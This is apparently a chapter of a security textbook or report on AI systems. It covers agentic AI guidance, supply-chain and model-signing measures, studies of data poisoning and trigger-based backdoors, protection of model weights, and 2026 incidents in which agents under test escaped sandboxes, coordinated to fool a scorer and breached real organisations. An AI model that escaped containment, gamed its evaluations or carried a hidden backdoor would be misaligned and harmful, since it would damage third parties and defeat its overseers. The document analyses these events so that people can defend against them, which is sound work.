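On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance that covers a system much like this one. The guidance, ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), was written jointly by six agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the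 agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the attacker acted under the agent's identity.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- *Privilege*: the agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity.
- *Design and configuration*: for example, the system checks a permission at start-up and never again.
- *Behaviour*: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it. The agencies imagine an agent that disables security updates in order to keep a system running.
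- *Structural*: agents and tools depend on one another, so that an error or a compromise in one spreads to the rest.
- *Accountability*: a decision passes through so many agents and logs that nobody can reconstruct what caused it.

The behaviour category covers harm that an agent can do without any attacker, which the wholesaler's list of attackers missed. An agent told to avoid late fees might pay an invoice that the company is disputing. The payment service cannot detect a dispute unless someone has recorded it, so the designer needs to add another rule that blocks payment on any purchase order marked "disputed".

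Many of the design measures apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to agents. Each agent gets its own cryptographic identity and only the privileges its job requires, with credentials that expire when the job ends. The system checks authorisation at every request. When a situation is uncertain, the agent stops and refers the matter to a human. Other measures are more specific to agents. Agents can't extend their own privileges or write to the logs, and only the designers or operators decide which actions need approval.

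The guidance recommends more than a hundred practices without ranking them, which makes it hard for a small company to follow. Some of the practices are also weaker than others. For example, one is to have several agents approve an action of moderate importance, but if they all read the same e-mail, the same injection could fool them all. A spending limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

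The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and consider other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. This seems inconsistent with their detailed advice on approving high-impact actions. One explanation is that an agent approved for low-risk work could move on to riskier work, which the agencies also recommend controls to prevent.

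Paying invoices was clearly not a low-risk task in the first design. The wholesaler could argue that it is now, because the worst loss through the model is €4,000 and the risk depends on the permissions as much as on the task. But bank details and prices are sensitive, and a strict reader of the guidance would let the agent prepare payments and have a person release them all. As a compromise, the company could follow the agencies' advice to expand autonomy in stages. It could start with a person releasing every payment, compare the agent's proposals with the clerks' decisions for three months, and turn on automatic payments only if the errors are few and small.

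Some systems should not be built. The NCSC post advises that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. Developers can consider this possibility under Provision 5.1.2-1, which requires a documented assessment of security risks as part of deciding whether to create the system.

### The harness around the model

Most of the protections in the wholesaler's design are outside the model. In a July update on using AI for cyber defence, ASD (2026) called the software around one or more models a harness. The harness handles planning and tool use, checks outputs and coordinates multiple agents. ASD cites benchmark results in which a well-built harness mattered as much for capability as the model.

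In September, ASD released guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk in agentic systems. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges organisations to put controls in the harness. For the wholesaler, these would include the interpreter's policy and the list of tools the agent may call.

A company can therefore alter its risk a great deal without changing the model. If a vendor's update to the harness lets the agent remember earlier e-mails, a prompt injection that arrives on Monday could influence a payment on Thursday. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires threat modelling to be repeated whenever a new setting or configuration option brings security risks, so updates to the harness should prompt it too.

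### What the controls cost

The restrictions make the agent less useful. It can't answer a supplier's question or pay a new supplier on the same day, and employees have to handle the exceptions. Suppose a clerk needs eight minutes to process an invoice by hand, or 80 hours a month for all 600. If approving an invoice that the agent has prepared takes three minutes, and a quarter of the invoices need approval, the approvals take seven and a half hours a month. Checking the list of automatic payments for ten minutes every working day adds another three and a half. The company still saves 69 of its 80 hours, and the reduction in risk seems worth the other 11.

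If a person approved every invoice, the company would save 50 hours and might be no safer. The clerk would see about 29 invoices a day, nearly all correct, and after a few months she would have little reason to read the next one carefully. She is much more likely to give her attention to seven a day, each new, large or odd in some way. The agencies rely heavily on human approval, but they offer no evidence of how well people keep reviewing carefully over time.

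Approval also has to come before the action, because an agent can do damage faster than a person watching it can step in. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* describes an agent that wiped the production database of PocketOS, a start-up, in nine seconds.

The approving clerk's screen should show the original invoice next to the purchase order and the registered account. If it shows the agent's summary of the invoice instead, an attacker who has influenced the agent has also influenced what the clerk reads. EN 304 223 only recommends making outputs easy for people to assess, but if a company counts human oversight as a risk control, provision 5.1.4-3 requires it to verify the technical measures behind that oversight. One way to do this is to add two false invoices to the queue each month and record how many the clerk rejects. If she misses several, the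 company should improve the screen or lower the amounts that one person can release, rather than send her more invoices, which would make matters worse.

### Signs of a threat model written for the file

A threat model that nobody used can look much like one that shaped the system, so a reviewer should first ask the developer which permission or feature it dropped because of the threat model. If the developer can't name one, the threat model probably came after the design. The dates of the two may confirm this.

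A threat model for the invoice agent that discusses membership inference at length but never mentions e-mail almost certainly came from a template. One that lists no remaining risks is also suspicious, since even the standard warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. An honest threat model would state that a registered supplier could steal €4,000 and name the manager who accepted that risk.

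The reviewer then compares the document with the live system. With the operator's consent, she uses the agent's own credentials to request a one-euro payment to an unregistered account, change a supplier's bank details, and delete a log entry. All three attempts should fail, and somebody should notice them. She can also compare the record of configuration changes with revisions to the threat model. If the company connected a new tool in March but last revised the model in January, it may not have met its duty to reconsider the threats.

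Provision 5.1.3-2 requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell end-users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so for her last check, which needs no technical skill, she asks a clerk in the accounts department whether anyone has told him that an e-mail can mislead the agent.

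## Securing data, models and suppliers

The payment service limits how much money the wholesaler could lose to a bad model, but the wholesaler still wants to avoid running one. Suppose its developer downloads an open-weight model (one whose maker publishes the weights), fine-tunes it on 5,000 old invoices, and connects it to the accounting system with several dozen free code libraries. Outsiders made nearly all of these parts, including the invoices.

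EN 304 223 deals with such parts in several places. In the order in which a developer would do the work, the provisions are:

| Step | Provision | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| List the parts and how they depend on one another | 5.2.1-1 | Shall |
| Document where public training data came from | 5.2.4-2 | Shall |
| Record each page's address and the time of collection | 5.2.4-2.1 | Should |
| Check that a model is authentic before loading it | 5.2.1-2, using the hashes released under 5.2.4-1.2 | Shall have processes and tools |
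| Use file formats that can't run code | None; 5.2.3-1, on secure supply chain processes, arguably implies it | – |
| Re-run evaluations on models from outside | 5.2.3-3 | Shall |
| Keep a known good state to return to | 5.2.1-3.1 | Should |

### An inventory that includes models and data

For code, the inventory is a software bill of materials, which a company can search when someone finds a flaw in a component. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 with partners abroad, sets out what such a bill should contain. The document replaces an American list from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

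A bill of materials needs further entries for models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cyber agencies, published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, which supplement those for an ordinary one. The 50 elements fall into seven clusters: the bill itself, the system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. The wholesaler would benefit most from the entries on a model's hash and lineage. If somebody finds a backdoor in the base model, the wholesaler can tell from the lineage that its fine-tuned version descends from that model, even though the two files have different names and hashes.

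The G7 list is voluntary and has some odd gaps. It includes timestamps for systems and models but not for datasets, and its entry on dataset provenance covers sources, collection methods and processing without mentioning dates. A developer could fill in all 50 elements and still omit the collection times that ETSI recommends recording. Anyone who writes a bill of materials without access to the model file is supposed to mark the hash as unknown, so customers of closed models may often have no hash to check. The group also considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which would have been one of the more informative entries for an agent that pays invoices, but left it out, partly because countries may handle the subject differently.

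### 250 documents

The provisions on training data assume that developers will rarely spot poisoned text in advance. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how little poisoned text an attacker needs. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew.

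The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

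The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuning result should worry the wholesaler more than the main result, because a dishonest supplier could have written a few hundred of the wholesaler's 5,000 invoices.

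A backdoor that produces gibberish is fairly harmless, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that work on a computer's command line. The implanted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on that company's machines. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts,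 compared with 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, with a rate of 10.5% for the largest agent.

The two studies together do not show that 250 web pages can hijack an agent. In the agent study, a share of 0.1% means 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times what the gibberish attack needed. The agent attack sometimes succeeded at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, but that could mean very few of the 32 attempts. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The agent attack grew stronger with model size, while the gibberish attack worked about equally well at every size.

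Attackers can plant malicious text in pretraining data without owning a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how they could use features that let anyone contribute to other people's sites. Earlier work looked at sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set.

### What the records are good for

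If the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the 2025 study came from pages of 1,000 tokens each, 250 of the 260 million pages would be poisoned. A reviewer who read 1,000 pages at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing a poisoned one. Automated filters can search every page, but they may miss the poison that worked best against agents, which was plain prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. The developer will probably learn about a poisoned page from someone else, and will need the records then.

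These records have to be detailed to be useful. A list of websites is not enough, because the poisoned text may be in a comment on a respectable site. The time of collection matters because an attacker can post a text, wait for the developer's crawler (the program that collects pages) to copy it, and then delete it. The address and time only show that the developer collected the page, so a careful developer also keeps a copy of the text. At 200 bytes per page, the addresses and times for 260 million pages would take up about 52 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. ETSI could reasonably have made recording them a requirement ("shall").

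The developer can use a match to identify which models were trained on the page, but by then people may have been using those models for a year. The developer can withdraw the models, retrain them without the page, which is expensive, or train them further on clean data, which may not remove the page's effect. Records shorten the investigation, but protection in the meantime has to come from limits on what the model can do.

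### What a hash proves, and what a signature adds

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight in a model file changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one, and trying files at random would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, a 78-digit number. If two files have the same hash, they are therefore identical for all practical purposes. A match is not evidence of who made the file or whether it is safe.

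A digital signature ties the hash to a signer. The developer keeps one key private, publishes another, and uses the private key to compute the signature from the hash. Anyone can use the public key to check that only the holder of the private key could have made the signature. Users can therefore check a hash from any source, even a website that an attacker controls, as long as they have the right public key.

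A model usually consists of many files, so a signing tool has to cover them together. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues released such a tool under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest, so altering any file breaks the signature. The tool supports models of any format and size, and several ways of managing keys. One is Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an account the signer already has, so she doesn't have to guard a key for years. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command for checking a model specifies the identity the user expects and the login provider that confirms it.

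Users have to get that identity right. In a 2023 demonstration known as PoisonGPT, researchers altered an open model so that it stated a falsehood, and uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real developer's. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, because the altered model either fails the check or can be traced to the attacker. But a user who accepts any valid signature will still accept an impostor's model, because the impostor can validly sign it under his own identity.

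| What went wrong | Hash shown next to the download | Signature checked against the right identity |
|---|---|---|
| The file was damaged on the way | Caught | Caught |
| An attacker replaced the file only | Caught | Caught |
| An attacker replaced the file and the hash | Missed | Caught |
| An impostor published under a similar name | Missed | Caught |
| A thief has the developer's signing key | Missed | Missed |
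| The training data contained a backdoor | Missed | Missed |

Google conceded that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model and recommended adding a record of how the developer built it. EN 304 223 requires only the hashes. Some companies go further. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) also describes work on signing datasets and agent workflows.

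### Model files that can't run code

Users should check a model before loading it because loading a malicious file can trigger an attack, even if they never use the model. For years, programmers usually saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. One kind of instruction can call almost any function on the computer, including one that sends passwords to an attacker.

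The safetensors format removes this route because its files contain no instructions for the loading program to execute. Each file consists of a header, which gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. Since early 2025, PyTorch, the most common library for building models, has by default loaded only weights and a short list of approved data types from pickle files.

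Some models in a safe format still come with Python scripts that the user has to run, and these need the same review as any other code from a stranger. If a model exists only as a pickle, the wholesaler's developer can convert it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, but this does not remove any backdoor in the weights.

### Evaluations and a state to return to

Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they plan to use. The wholesaler could do this by having the model read 500 invoices for which clerks have already recorded the correct amounts. The test would reveal a supplier's inflated claims, a faulty conversion or the wrong model file.

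A tester who doesn't know the trigger would almost certainly miss a backdoor. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the malicious command. The better defence, described in the previous section, is an environment that blocks the agent from downloading and running scripts, so that the malicious command does no harm even if the trigger sets it off.

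If something goes wrong, the operator needs an earlier version to restore. That version has to include the weights, libraries, prompts and settings, with their hashes, and be stored where the running system can't write. A "known good" version has only passed the checks used at the time, so it may still contain a backdoor. If the backdoor came from a web page, the operator can use the data records to identify which versions were saved before that page was added to the data.

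### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call language models from many providers. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give their understanding of how it happened:

1. The company's release system ran a security scanner, Trivy, without fixing which version to use. Attackers had compromised Trivy.
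2. The scanner shared an environment with the rest of the release process, where long-lived publishing passwords were available to every step.
3. With those passwords, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python libraries. The source code itself stayed clean.

The malware collected passwords and cloud keys from the machines that installed it. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but at PyPI's average of roughly 1,700 LiteLLM installs a minute, that would account for only about 68,000 downloads.

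An inventory with fixed versions, which programmers call a lock file, would have helped. It records the exact version and hash of every library, and the installer rejects anything else. Comparing the download with the hash on PyPI would not have helped, since the attackers' files were genuine uploads with correct hashes. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs simply took the newest version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that customers who used its official ready-to-run image were not affected, because that image fixes its versions. Fixing Trivy's version in the same way would probably have protected LiteLLM too.

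The lock file needs hashes as well as version numbers. Until July 2026, someone with stolen publishing credentials could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release on PyPI. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, according to its engineer Seth Larson, quoted in Willison (2026). Larson knew of no attacks that had used the gap.

PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", under which the installer ignores any version newer than a set age, such as three days. This would have kept both bad versions out. A cooldown can also delay urgent repairs, so some update tools skip it for security fixes.

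Returning to a known good state was easy in this case. LiteLLM checked its earlier releases against the source code and published a list of safe ones with their hashes. But going back to version 1.82.6 doesn't make stolen passwords safe again, so LiteLLM also told affected users to replace every secret on their machines.

### How much open-source developers can carry

ETSI's standard counts individuals as developers and includes open-source models, so in principle it covers a student who publishes a fine-tuned model. It notes that some provisions are "less applicable" to systems with open-source models but doesn't list them. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for the rules on open source, but that clause is about infrastructure and doesn't mention open source.

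It seems sensible to divide security work by the effort it takes. A volunteer can publish hashes in a minute, sign a model with one command, and easily save addresses and times while the crawler is running, though recovering them afterwards is nearly impossible. Responding to an attack takes far more work. LiteLLM, a company with staff, brought in two outside security firms, replaced its credentials, paused releases and began rebuilding its release system. Most of the 700 to 800 projects that people add to PyPI every day have no comparable resources.

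Platforms can take over some of the security work. PyPI has required a second login factor for publishing since the start of 2024, and its "Trusted Publishers" feature replaces long-lived passwords with ones that expire quickly. These measures protect thousands of projects whose maintainers never think about security. They also cost money, and an outside organization, Alpha-Omega, funds the roles of the two security specialists who wrote PyPI's report.

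The remaining responsibility falls to whoever deploys the software. Under provision 5.2.3-2 of EN 304 223, operators who use a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add safeguards and share the justification with end-users. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is similar. It largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but manufacturers who build it into their products must exercise due diligence. This seems fair, since companies earn money from models that volunteers develop for free. But it also lets companies rely on that free work indefinitely without paying for its upkeep, and nothing in EN 304 223 discourages this.

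### Checking the parts

A reviewer first lists the model files and libraries that the running system has loaded and compares their hashes with the inventory. Anything that isn't in the inventory counts against the company, even if it is harmless. On a test machine, she changes one byte in a copy of the model and starts the system, which should refuse to load the altered copy.

For a model trained on public data, she picks a page from the developer's records and supposes that someone has reported it as poisoned. The developer should be able to name every model trained on the page and show what the page contained on the day it was collected. She also asks for the evaluation results on any model from outside, and checks that the company produced them itself before the model went live.

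Last, she has the operator restore the known good state on a spare machine and repeat those evaluations. If the scores differ from the originals, the backup is missing something, perhaps an old library or a prompt that somebody edited without recording the change.

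## Protecting model weights and test environments

The wholesaler's developer downloaded a model whose weights are public, so nobody needs to steal them. A company that keeps its weights private has more to lose from theft, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring.

Two provisions of EN 304 223 cover the protection of model weights and test environments. Provision 5.2.1-4.2 is loosely worded and requires "proportionate protections" for confidential weights. Provision 5.2.2-3 requires dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege. ETSI doesn't specify in either provision which attacker to defend against, so the developer has to decide.

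### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), most of them from the American research organisation RAND, sorted attackers by their resources and asked what it would take to stop each kind. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 distinct routes of attack and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels:

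| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of the attacker | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One capable person, several days, $1,000 | Prompt software updates, strong logins |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted storage, access logs, penetration tests |
| SL3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | Few copies, few people with access, checks on insiders |
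| SL4 | A leading cyber power on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Weights stay encrypted even while the model runs |
| SL5 | A leading cyber power on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, special hardware |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The levels are preliminary benchmarks, so a developer could adopt every measure at its level and still fail to stop the attacker it planned for.

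Even SL3 is demanding. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that some developers' weights were still on researchers' laptops, where copies are hard to track. RAND thought no company could reach SL5 without help from a government's security agencies.

### A protection with numbers in it

Suppose a developer chooses SL3 for a model with 400 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 800 gigabytes. The developer writes down three commitments: no employee acting alone can export the weights, the servers that hold them send at most 10 megabits per second to the outside world, and somebody responds to an alarm within four hours.

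The speed limit works because the weights are much larger than the answers the model sends. A thief could copy the weights in about 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, but would need more than seven days at 10 megabits per second. The slower connection can still carry about 300,000 word fragments per second, enough for some 6,000 customers reading answers at once. A thief could first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which would make the model slightly worse but cut the copying time to 44 hours. A four-hour response time is therefore sensible, while a weekly review of the logs would come too late.

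Anthropic announced limits of this kind on outgoing traffic in May 2025. They don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the developer needs the other commitments too.

### Later work, the EU code and developers' claims

RAND's scale has since become a common vocabulary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) starts to turn the top level, SL5, into requirements for data centres. It describes SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, which is a cautious claim for the highest level. An essay for IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

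RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind models, listing 44 routes of attack and defining its own five levels. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. Provision 5.2.1-4.2 mentions only training data and weights, so a developer could conform while leaving its research notes unprotected.

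The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a requirement. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and a company can use the code to show that it complies. The code's safety and security chapter requires each company that signs to state which attackers its protections should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, a group that roughly matches the SL3 attacker.

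The chapter then lists measures that an assessor could check. The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypts stored copies with at least 256-bit security, and audits who has access at least every six months. It may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. Models that are less capable than one already free to download are exempt. This exemption makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead.

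Developers' statements about their own security are harder to compare. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend RAND's security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 protections were aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers and did not cover the most sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now states the goal as preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models.

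Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes work that began in April 2026. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI also promises tighter control of access to weights in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These are the right kind of measures, but neither post gives a RAND security level, so outsiders can't tell which attackers either company expects to stop.

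### Why tests need containment

These measures protect the model from people. In 2026, developers found that they also had to protect other people from models under test.

A cybersecurity evaluation measures how well a model can break into computers. To find the limit of its ability, testers switch off safeguards that would normally block such work and give the model tools for running code. They often do this before release, when nobody knows what the model can do. Anthropic adds that these tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even a rare failure is likely to happen.

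Such exercises are low-risk only as long as the model can't reach real targets. Testers used to think that using fictional targets was enough to keep the risk low.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for open models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (OpenAI, 2026), the agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct internet access. But they could install software from an internal package server that could reach the internet. Many workloads used the same credential for that server.

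The agents turned the package server into a message board and, by exploiting flaws nobody had known about, into a way out. OpenAI had several chances to notice:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't have to stop.
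- On 5 July, after the package server had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known flaw.
- On 7 July, the cybersecurity tests resumed. A day later, agents were back on the internet by a different route.
- From 11 to 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
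- On 19 July, an alert started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents a day later.

Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely concedes this and says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

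OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

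Many of the agents could not have passed the test honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 probably have no solution. Checking that a task is solvable used to be just part of good test design, but with capable agents it is also a security measure.

The outside report has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and agreed that the company could redact non-public information. They did not examine OpenAI's response or planned repairs, so the account of which controls failed comes from OpenAI.

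### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models didn't have to break out of the evaluation environment, which belonged to Irregular. It had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, although the prompt told the models that it had none.

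Irregular's chief executive co-wrote RAND's report. Guarding model weights and containing a test are different jobs, and skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other.

The models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. In the most serious case, one reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. When there were signs that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better, but rightly warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

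Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding any of them. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, automatically and after the tests had finished. The two victims it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developers intend). By the end of August, it blamed both. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

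| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A shared server offered a way around the sandbox | The internet connection was open and nobody had checked it |
| Credentials | Many workloads shared one | Not a cause |
| Monitoring | Monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on these tests | No real-time monitoring that could have caught the problem |
| Response | Staff let a suspicious run continue and restarted tests too soon | No alarm to respond to |
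| Instructions | Simpler prompts than in its products | A false statement that there was no internet access |

### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package server from the affected research environment and began to put two independent layers of network controls around risky workloads. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It also locked down the weights of the model family behind most of the attack. This was supposedly complete by 23 July, but six days later staff found another version of the model still running. A complete register of copies, as in the EU code, is meant for this kind of situation.

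OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but somewhat generous, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the same incident. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had never seen.

Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asked outside testers to commit to a set of practices:

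- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Under close supervision, the model first tries to escape, ideally from one sandbox inside another.
- Testers confirm that each task is solvable in principle.
- The prompt gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims about the environment.
- A monitor that knows the limits watches the run and ends it if the model crosses them.

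OpenAI's process is slower. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took about three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's servers. But the malicious package in Anthropic's case was online for only about an hour.

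### Australia's guidance on test environments

On 12 November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test AI models and agents for cybersecurity work. It focuses on tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and on tests with reduced safeguards. It excludes agents in everyday use, which ASD's earlier guidance on permissions covers.

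Its first key action is threat modelling of how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access. This reverses the usual exercise. The wholesaler considered who might write to its agent, whereas a tester has to consider what the agent could do with each service it can reach. In OpenAI's sandbox, doing so would have led testers to the package server.

The agency also wants testers to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. Giving each run its own credential, instead of sharing one across workloads, lets investigators see which run misused a credential. If the credential also expires when the run ends, an agent can't pass it on for others to use later.

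The agency also advises testers to rehearse an emergency shutdown and make sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. An untested plan may depend on a tool that can stop one agent but not a thousand. A developer can easily turn this advice into a requirement: before each series of tests, the test team shall stop every agent, revoke its credentials and record how long this took.

Finally, the guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's prompt, for example, described a barrier that didn't exist. Better prompts do help. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, the prompt and surrounding software from its products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent may be enough to cause harm.

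### When the intruder is the system itself

Most norms and standards assume that the attacker is outside and the AI system is the victim. UN norm (i) covers tampering with products, the G7's Hiroshima code covers theft of weights, and EN 304 223 defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate an AI model. In July, Hugging Face was attacked from outside, but the attack came from OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI had no outside attacker to keep out. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew whose agents they were.

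The text of EN 304 223 covers some of what went wrong:

| Failure | Nearest provision | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A shared credential for the package server | 5.1.2-6: grant only the permissions a system needs ("shall") | Good |
| A way from the sandbox to the internet | 5.2.2-3: separate environments ("shall") | Partial; covers development and tuning |
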